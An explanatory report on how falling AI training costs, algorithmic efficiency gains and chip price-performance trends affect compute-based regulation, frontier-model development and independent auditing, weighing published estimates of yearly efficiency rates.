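# How falling AI costs affect who can build frontier models, regulate them and audit them

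## Efficiency, computing power and the rules that rely on it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general ability of its time. The computation used to train one is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. By late 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, and a frontier run cost about $500 million in computing alone. Few organisations can pay that much, and governments have relied on this to regulate AI. The United States restricts exports of the best chips to China, and the European Union's AI Act by default treats a model trained with 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. But each year a given ability takes less computation to produce, and each unit of computation costs less. AI policy researchers disagree about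 how well such rules can work as this continues. Some people hope the same trend will let outsiders check what the leading companies build.

### How a model uses computation

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's prediction errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining, so lower is better.

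A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates it for 809 models by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token, of which two run the model forward and four work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

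After pretraining comes post-training, much of it now reinforcement learning. Developers set the model tasks, often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Computation goes into generating the attempts and again into adjusting the parameters. Post-training has usually been the cheaper stage, though developers can shift the balance. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes. (Epoch AI is a research institute that measures trends in AI.)

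Running a finished model to get answers is called inference. Each token of output takes roughly two operations per parameter, so one answer takes very little computing compared with a training run. Total inference can still be large, because reasoning systems write out long chains of intermediate steps to get better results, and millions of people use a popular model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. At the three companies Epoch AI compared (OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai), the final training run is a small part of research and development spending on computing. Most quoted "training costs" cover only that run and leave out the experiments the developer used to work out how to do it.

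### From dollars to ability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how money is converted into model performance in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget of *b* = f_h(*i*) FLOP, where f_h depends on the hardware. That budget produces a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a depends on the algorithms, so *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, and their gains multiply. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

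*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives figures that allow a rough calculation of what it takes to train a language model. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A training run might use 30 percent of that, or about 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. On H100s, training GPT-4 would take about 19 million chip-hours, or 8,700 chips running for ninety days. At the rental price of the time, $5.60 per chip-hour, this would cost about $105 million. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so training would use about 24 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, excluding cooling.

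Four different quantities go by the name of efficiency, and each changes this calculation in a different place.

| Efficiency | What it measures | Effect on the GPT-4 example if it alone doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Computing speed that a dollar spent on chips buys (FLOP/s per dollar) | The bill falls to about $52 million; FLOP and electricity stay the same |
| Energy efficiency | Computation per unit of energy (FLOP per joule, which equals FLOP/s per watt) | Electricity falls to 12 million kilowatt-hours; FLOP stay the same |
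| Training efficiency | How little training compute a given ability needs | The run needs 10^25 FLOP, so money and electricity both halve |
| Inference efficiency | How little computation a trained model needs for an answer of given quality | Training costs the same; each answer takes half the computation |

A new generation of chips usually improves price-performance and energy efficiency together, though by different amounts. Training efficiency improves through better algorithms and better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this improvement as a leftward shift in the curve of ability against training compute, so the same ability requires less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. After a fourfold gain, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have required 4 × 10^25 FLOP at the reference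 date. This is a simplification, because some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they help large runs more than small ones.

The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. This is a gain in inference efficiency, which changes separately from training efficiency, so it can't be used to infer what it costs to train a model.

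### Two meanings of "efficiency gap"

An "efficiency gap" can mean the difference between what an ability costs today and what it will cost later, or the difference between two actors at the same moment, one of whom gets more out of a chip, a watt or a FLOP. Mertens and colleagues estimated both from scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test. Because of progress shared across the field, a given score took 7.5 times less training compute around the end of 2024 than in early 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek got an estimated 2.3 times as much from each FLOP as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within a single company, the efficiency of models varied by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

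The figure for Microsoft needs careful interpretation because the six-times rule counts only the FLOP used to train the model itself. When a developer uses distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, the count leaves out the teacher's training, so the new model appears to have needed very little compute. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, along with good datasets and engineering skill, among the things that may set one developer apart.

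Actors also differ in the hardware they have and how efficiently they use it. A team that used 45 percent of its chips' peak speed instead of 30 would cut GPT-4's computing bill by a third. An actor who cannot buy the best chips can use a larger number of weaker ones, though this takes more money and electricity. These gaps between actors affect policy differently from the fall in cost over time. When costs fall for everyone, newcomers can do what only a few could do before, whereas an advantage that one actor keeps private helps only that actor, who may well be the leader already.

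### Why regulators chose computation

An AI developer needs computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that computing power is the easiest of the four to govern.

Large-scale training is hard to conceal altogether. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling, and it sits in an industrial building with a permit and a grid connection. However, an owner could hide a cluster underground, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

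Two actors cannot use the same chip at the same moment, so whoever holds computing power can refuse others access to it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* records that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. This gives a regulator only a few companies to deal with. Algorithms are harder to restrict, since a published method can be copied at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

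Training compute can also be counted, since chips have known speeds, and a regulator can compare a FLOP count with the limit in a statute. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple decision rule that subjects entities above a set value to more scrutiny than those below it. They point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas test results come only afterwards and harm in the world later still. A law that imposes duties during training must use a quantity known in advance.

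The last reason is that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of these chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. The use of advanced chips is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

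A model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Training compute is therefore a rough proxy for what a general-purpose model can do, and a less reliable one for how dangerous it is.

Most of these rules aim at training because use is much harder to police. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strong restraints on AI. Once someone has stolen or published a model's parameters, copies can run almost anywhere. Policies built on this reasoning include export controls on chips and reporting duties, such as the one that a since-rescinded US executive order attached to training runs above 10^26 operations. Barnett prefers a stricter policy, under which states would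 prohibit training above an agreed limit and verify one another's compliance.

### The argument that efficiency undermines the rules

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to this approach. Sastry and colleagues had already conceded much of the case in 2024: governing AI through computing power works better when an ability takes a lot of computation, when computation is expensive, and when using it requires a large data centre, and long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

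1. The training compute and the money needed for a given ability fall every year.
2. So actors outside the leading companies soon reach that ability.
3. Compute-based rules work only while the ability needs scarce, countable computing power.
4. So the rules lose their grip.

Strictly speaking, only 1 and 3 are premises. The other two are inferences, and each needs more than it states.

How soon outsiders can afford to build a model that a leader has already built depends on how far behind they start as well as on how fast costs fall. Suppose the cost of building that model falls by a factor of *g* each year and an outsider's budget is *k* times smaller than what the leader spent. If nothing else changes, the outsider can afford it after log *k* / log *g* years. A hundredfold shortfall closes in a little over four years if *g* is 3, and in two if *g* is 10. The published estimates Barnett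 cites, which cover only training compute, range from 3 to 60. The formula also assumes that the outsider lacks only money and learns of the improvements as soon as the leader does.

Barnett's paper makes the most explicit claim that rules depend on computing power being scarce. He argues that a limit on training compute works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and every model trainable below the limit is harmless. Efficiency gains threaten both conditions. Regulators must keep lowering the limit to catch the same dangerous ability, and eventually the training fits on clusters too small to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer GPU is enough and the limit no longer works. *Beyond Training* (2026) raises a similar concern about rules that monitor inference instead, because a usage threshold that identifies powerful models today will later be too high to catch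 them. Extra inference can also substitute for training compute, so a model below the training limit may perform like one above it.

According to Sastry and colleagues, how much efficiency gains weaken rules based on computing power depends on whether absolute or relative ability matters. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the same efficiency gain. The access effect lets more actors afford a given level of ability, while the performance effect lets every actor, including the leaders, reach a higher level with the same budget. The access effect is a problem for rules meant to keep a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, out of most hands. Rules meant to monitor whoever is building the most capable models may still identify the right developers, because those developers may still use the most computing power as long as more computation keeps improving ability.

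A related but more hopeful claim is that falling costs will make independent auditing affordable. In a third-party audit, an outside body assesses a model or its developer to check safety claims or compliance with rules. Sastry and colleagues worry that the gap in computing power between companies and universities leaves less research devoted to verifying what companies say. If so, cheaper computation ought to help. Auditors usually test models that someone else has trained, so price-performance and inference efficiency matter much more to them than training efficiency. The claim also assumes that computing power is what auditors lack.

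## How fast the computation needed for a given ability falls

The case against compute-based rules starts from the premise that a given ability takes less training compute every year. Researchers who have measured this agree that the compute needed is falling, but their headline estimates of the rate range from a factor of about 2 to 60 a year. If only training efficiency changed, an outsider with a hundredth of a leader's budget could afford to match the leader's current model in six to seven years at the slowest rate, and in just over one year at the fastest.

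### What an efficiency gain is

If one developer trains several models of different sizes by the same method, a chart of their ability against the logarithm of training compute shows them close to a rising line. Better algorithms or data shift that line to the left, and the size of the shift is the compute efficiency gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f, where the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the performance the old method reaches with C FLOP.

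If f is the same at every scale, the old and new lines are parallel and a single number describes the gain. If f grows with C, the new line is steeper, and a claim like "this method is ten times more efficient" is true at only one scale. Nearly all published rates assume parallel lines.

A yearly rate can also refer to either catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise what the most capable models can do. The two rates can differ because distillation, for example, greatly reduces the computation needed to copy an existing ability, but as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't let a developer whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP reach higher abilities with another 10^25. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for outsiders trying to match last year's leaders.

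### Two methods of estimation

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a level of ability, finds the models that reach it, and plots the training compute of those that used the least against their release dates. The slope of the fitted line gives the yearly fall. Few models with known training compute fall within any narrow band of ability, so one unusual pair can largely determine the slope. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Anson Ho gives this example in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, along with an ability level at which the fitted line falls 30,000-fold a year. Analysts can exclude such cases and take the median across ability levels, but the result then depends partly on which cases they exclude.

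The second method fits one equation to compute, ability and time together. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied it to the years 2012 to 2023. They gathered results for over 400 language models on three standard collections of test text and kept the 231 whose size, training data and date they knew. Their starting point was a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

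Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the part of the loss that no model can remove. The formula is then adjusted so that parameters and data count for more each year. A model from year Y performs as if it had N·exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D·exp(β′(Y − Y₀)) tokens, where Y₀ is a reference year. Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters and effective data each double every sixteen months, effective compute doubles every eight.

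The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval about 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period. The estimate describes a past period that ended before the first reasoning models, and it covers only pretraining. During that period, growth in compute improved the models' predictions more than better algorithms did.

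*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to newer models and broader measures of ability. A benchmark that distinguishes between one year's models is usually too easy for the next year's, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. The paper therefore used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark. Each model has an ability q, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. The expected score is σ(s(q − d)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent, so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent.

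One analysis separates the effect of better methods from that of more compute by assuming that a model's ability is q = k log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta trained each generation of its LLaMA models in several sizes by one recipe, so only F varies within a generation, and the slope of q against log F gives k, which averaged 0.168 over three generations. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date instead gave a factor of about 9 a year, with estimates from 3 to 40.

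Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which measures how much ability models gain from extra compute. If k is estimated from the first LLaMA generation, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 5 a year. The factor is 4 with LLaMA 2 and 20 with LLaMA 3.1. The LLaMA 3.1 models gain less ability from extra compute, so the equation attributes more of the field's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but had no strong reason to exclude them.

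The highest headline figure, a 60-fold fall per year, comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 analysis of catch-up progress, which drew lines through models of similar ability. According to Epoch AI, however, Scher's median across ability levels was 16-fold and his overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. A statistical estimate by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker the same year was 3-fold.

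Ho weighs all of these estimates in his review and tries to include post-training, which most of them capture poorly. His best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023; statistical model | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
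| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 38 benchmarks on one scale; statistical model | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | The same | 9× | 3–40× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× |
| Scher (2025) | Lines at fixed ability levels | 20× (median 16×, headline 60×) | 2–200× |
| Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement across studies, with post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

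OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho's review estimates from how scores rose with compute across the GPT models that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. This rough check covers only one pair of models on one test, but it supports a rate of several times a year without relying on a large fitted dataset.

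Outsiders benefit only from progress they can learn about. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field amounted to a factor of 7.5 over a little less than two years, or roughly 3 a year. For a small developer, that rate is probably a safer guide than a factor of 10 a year, which also reflects methods the leading companies have kept secret.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

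Companies often keep their training compute secret, so every study relies on a limited number of models and on outsiders' guesses about how much compute many of them used. When Epoch AI recalculated the 2024 result with updated data, the central estimate stayed at 3 times a year, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64.

The statistical studies also can't easily tell whether more compute or better methods improved a model, because both have increased over time and the companies with the most compute tend to have the best methods. The 2024 study assumed that all developers working at the same date were equally skilled. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate much too high or much too low, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower. Ho, who co-wrote the study, concedes that the objection may be devastating.

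Studies also count different things. Studies that include models distilled from a larger model, or trained on text it generated, overstate the gain because their FLOP counts omit the larger model's computation. Most studies leave out much of post-training, which lowers their estimates. The first reasoning models improved results on the science and mathematics benchmarks GPQA and MATH by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, so a yearly rate depends heavily on whether the period includes such a jump. Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which inflates any rate based on benchmark scores. Ho thinks this effect is fairly small because the models also improve at other tasks.

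The faster rates compound to totals that are hard to explain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a rate of 10 times a year implies that it is about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Either the improvement came from something other than the design, or the same multiplier doesn't apply at every scale.

### Gains that grow with scale

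Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked for the missing gains by training small Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They varied one component at a time and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, they should have reduced it by a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of them needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Improvements overlap, so multiplying gains from separate papers gives too high a total.

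They then included published estimates for changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which run only part of the model for each token), 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the gains they had tested, these give a total of about 76. The 2024 study had found 22,000, nearly 300 times as much.

Scale could account for most of the difference. The team trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. After they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, the Transformer's loss followed 86.2·C^−0.093 and the LSTM's followed 39.7·C^−0.067, where C is training compute. At equal loss, the Transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to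 match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16. At the compute levels of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the fitted advantage is a factor of about 77.

A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 implied that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training data only as C^0.27, where C is compute. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, which meant that the old rule wasted more compute in larger runs.

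Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the training computation of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers reduces the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year since 2012. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88 percent of it in logarithmic terms.

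This extrapolation reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which took eight older GPUs three days. Raising or lowering the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the curve's value at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper, which Ho's review discusses, gave 6.3 and 26 for the two small-scale gains and over 20,000 for an extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP. The finding that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs rests on good fits within the range tested, but the size of that gain in a real training run is much less certain. The 2024 study can't settle it because its versions with changing exponents fitted the data almost as well as the simpler version chosen.

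If the result holds, how much a developer gains from a new method depends on its compute budget. By the exponents above, an actor with a hundredth of a leader's compute got only about a sixth of the leader's gain from switching to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10^16 FLOP was perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware. But nobody trains a useful language model with 10^16 FLOP, and a small company that can use 10^23 FLOP already gets nearly all of the historical gain.

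Much of the steady yearly progress that the 2024 study found did not reduce the compute needed for abilities Transformers already had. The compute budgets of notable models were also growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who keeps using the same Transformer design appears to improve by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but does not improve at all relative to last year's Transformer. On the study's own figures, a developer who already had a 2017-style Transformer gained about tenfold (3.7 × 2.6) in efficiency by 2023, or roughly 1.5 times a year, before counting better data. An outsider who expects the price of GPT-4's abilities to fall 10-fold every year because of these historical trends may have to wait much longer than planned.

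A scale-dependent method can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small experiments. Finding such methods takes large experiments that small developers and most universities cannot afford.

### Better data or better models

Ho notes in his review that models improved considerably over the preceding year while training compute grew little, which suggests that larger training runs don't explain all of the progress. He thinks most of the gains came from better data, an argument he credits mainly to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully and add large amounts of synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on environments for reinforcement learning.

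In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han attribute a 12.0-fold gain to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models at 10^19 FLOP. If the two gains multiply, data accounts for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues give data a much smaller role, a factor of 3 at most, because most older web datasets differ by no more than that in comparisons at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. They call the figure highly uncertain and accept that newer datasets may matter more. The value of data may also rise or fall as training runs grow, and 10^19 FLOP is a millionth of what a large run now uses.

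For small developers, the source of the gain matters as much as its size. Anyone can download a published dataset, and it saves a small team as much effort as it saves a large one. Data that a company buys from specialists or generates with its own best model benefits only that company, unless others train on the outputs of its products.

A small team can also develop a more efficient training recipe itself. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* describes how the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, beat every public open base model on tests of text prediction. By Magic's scaling curves, matching that result with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost over $100 million. These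 results cover pretraining only, and a competitor without such methods would still have to pay what DeepSeek's recipe costs.

### The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Developers rarely disclose pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, covering models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki proposed loss as a measure that developers could share.

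METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents this decline as evidence against the view that pretraining had run out of improvements.

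Neither number measures the rate of efficiency improvement, because loss falls both when a developer improves its methods and when it uses more compute. If the reducible part of the loss shrinks as effective compute to the power −0.093, the exponent from the small Transformers above, a 10 percent reduction takes about 3.1 times as much effective compute. A developer that used 3.1 times as many FLOP as before could get that reduction without improving its methods, while one that used half as many would have needed methods more than six times as efficient. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date and has no axis for compute. The exponent and the irreducible loss also differ between datasets, so outsiders cannot convert the curve into an efficiency gain.

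GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, against 0.904 for the earlier GPT-4o, but it was also a larger model, so the lower loss may not reflect greater efficiency. Efficiency can also improve while loss stays flat, if a developer reaches the same loss with a smaller run.

Loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. Reinforcement learning produced the higher scores of o1 and o3, and a measure of training efficiency based on loss would not count those gains.

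### Explanations for the 2026 acceleration

One possible explanation is that AI tools have made research faster. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), proposes a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its accumulated improvements and use computing power for which it had lacked a working training recipe. On this account, the fall is steep because delayed improvements arrived together, and part of it comes from larger runs. The timing fits, but gw presents this as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to know that it is true.

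The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small. He also raises a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line look too flat. It could not explain the drop in 2026, because the tokenizer changed two years earlier.

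Broader measures of ability did not accelerate to the same degree. In a note on 5 December, METR staff suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a benchmark usually lets it write a long answer, so a large improvement in loss need not bring an equal improvement in benchmark scores. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research, and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

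*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's loss curve. The values that 机器之心 reports run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a fall of about 0.018 a year. The loss of released models then fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, or about 0.022 a year. Including an unreleased November model at 0.225 raises the recent rate to about 0.043. Anthropic and OpenAI use different text and tokenizers, so their changes in pace can be compared but the sizes of their losses cannot. Anthropic's loss fell at most about two and a half times as fast as before, compared with seven times at OpenAI. That makes a cause particular to OpenAI, such as the backlog, more likely than a sudden jump in efficiency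 across the field.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has also stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. The industry's largest runs had probably passed that level by late 2025, so much of these models' improvement over rivals' earlier models must have come from better methods. Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress is now the main source of growth in ability, but that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A competitor could therefore afford the final run long before it could afford the work that lowered the run's cost.

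Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also suggest that improvements reach companies at different times. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer separates the index by company. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The writer suggests that Anthropic sped up because it made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or so after OpenAI. This shift cannot explain OpenAI's loss record, since reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. But the delay suggests that even a company with Anthropic's resources may need more than a year to get the full benefit of a rival's method, and smaller developers could need longer.

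## Chip efficiency and the growing demand for electricity

Chips have improved more slowly than training methods, with performance per dollar growing roughly 1.5 times a year and performance per watt roughly 1.4 times. Estimates of chip progress agree much better than those for training methods, partly because manufacturers publish the speed and power rating of their chips.

If a dollar buys 49 percent more computing speed each year, and the compute small developers need to train a model with a given ability falls threefold each year, the cost of training that model falls about 4.5-fold a year. An outsider with a hundredth of a leader's budget could then afford to train a model as capable as the leader's current one in about three years. The wait would be a little over four years with the fall in training compute alone, and more than eleven with better chips alone.

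### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI derived the 49 percent figure from its estimates of sales and prices for 24 AI chips from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, it divided the combined peak speed of all the chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarterly results rises by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66), so performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

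Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100. It then grew at close to 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on the GB300, a Blackwell chip, bought 2.3 times as much speed as a dollar spent on an H100. The three years of data contain only one large jump like this, so the fitted growth rate depends a good deal on the start and end dates.

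Speed per dollar has risen at similar rates over longer periods. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast. It therefore offers about 37 times the speed per dollar, which over nine years also works out at 49 percent a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and their release prices doubled every 5.03 years, which together imply that speed per dollar rose about 41 percent a year.

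Companies that design their own chips have a cost advantage over newcomers, and general progress in hardware does not remove it. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 nearly 1.9 times as much. Epoch AI prices the Google and Amazon chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, which Epoch AI's figures leave out.

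### What a watt buys

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, found that efficiency improved by 40 percent a year (confidence interval 30 to 60) across nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, and by 26 percent a year (23 to 29) across a broader set of 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023. The larger sample gives the more precise figure, but it includes many chips that no frontier developer would use.

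More recent chips fit either rate. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, draws 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and is 127 percent faster. EPRI calculates that it is 62 percent more energy efficient. The two chips began shipping about two years apart, so the gain is 27 percent a year. Google's TPU v6 was 67 percent more efficient than the TPU v5e, released a little over a year earlier.

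Data on whole sites extend the trend into 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt grows by about 43 percent a year.

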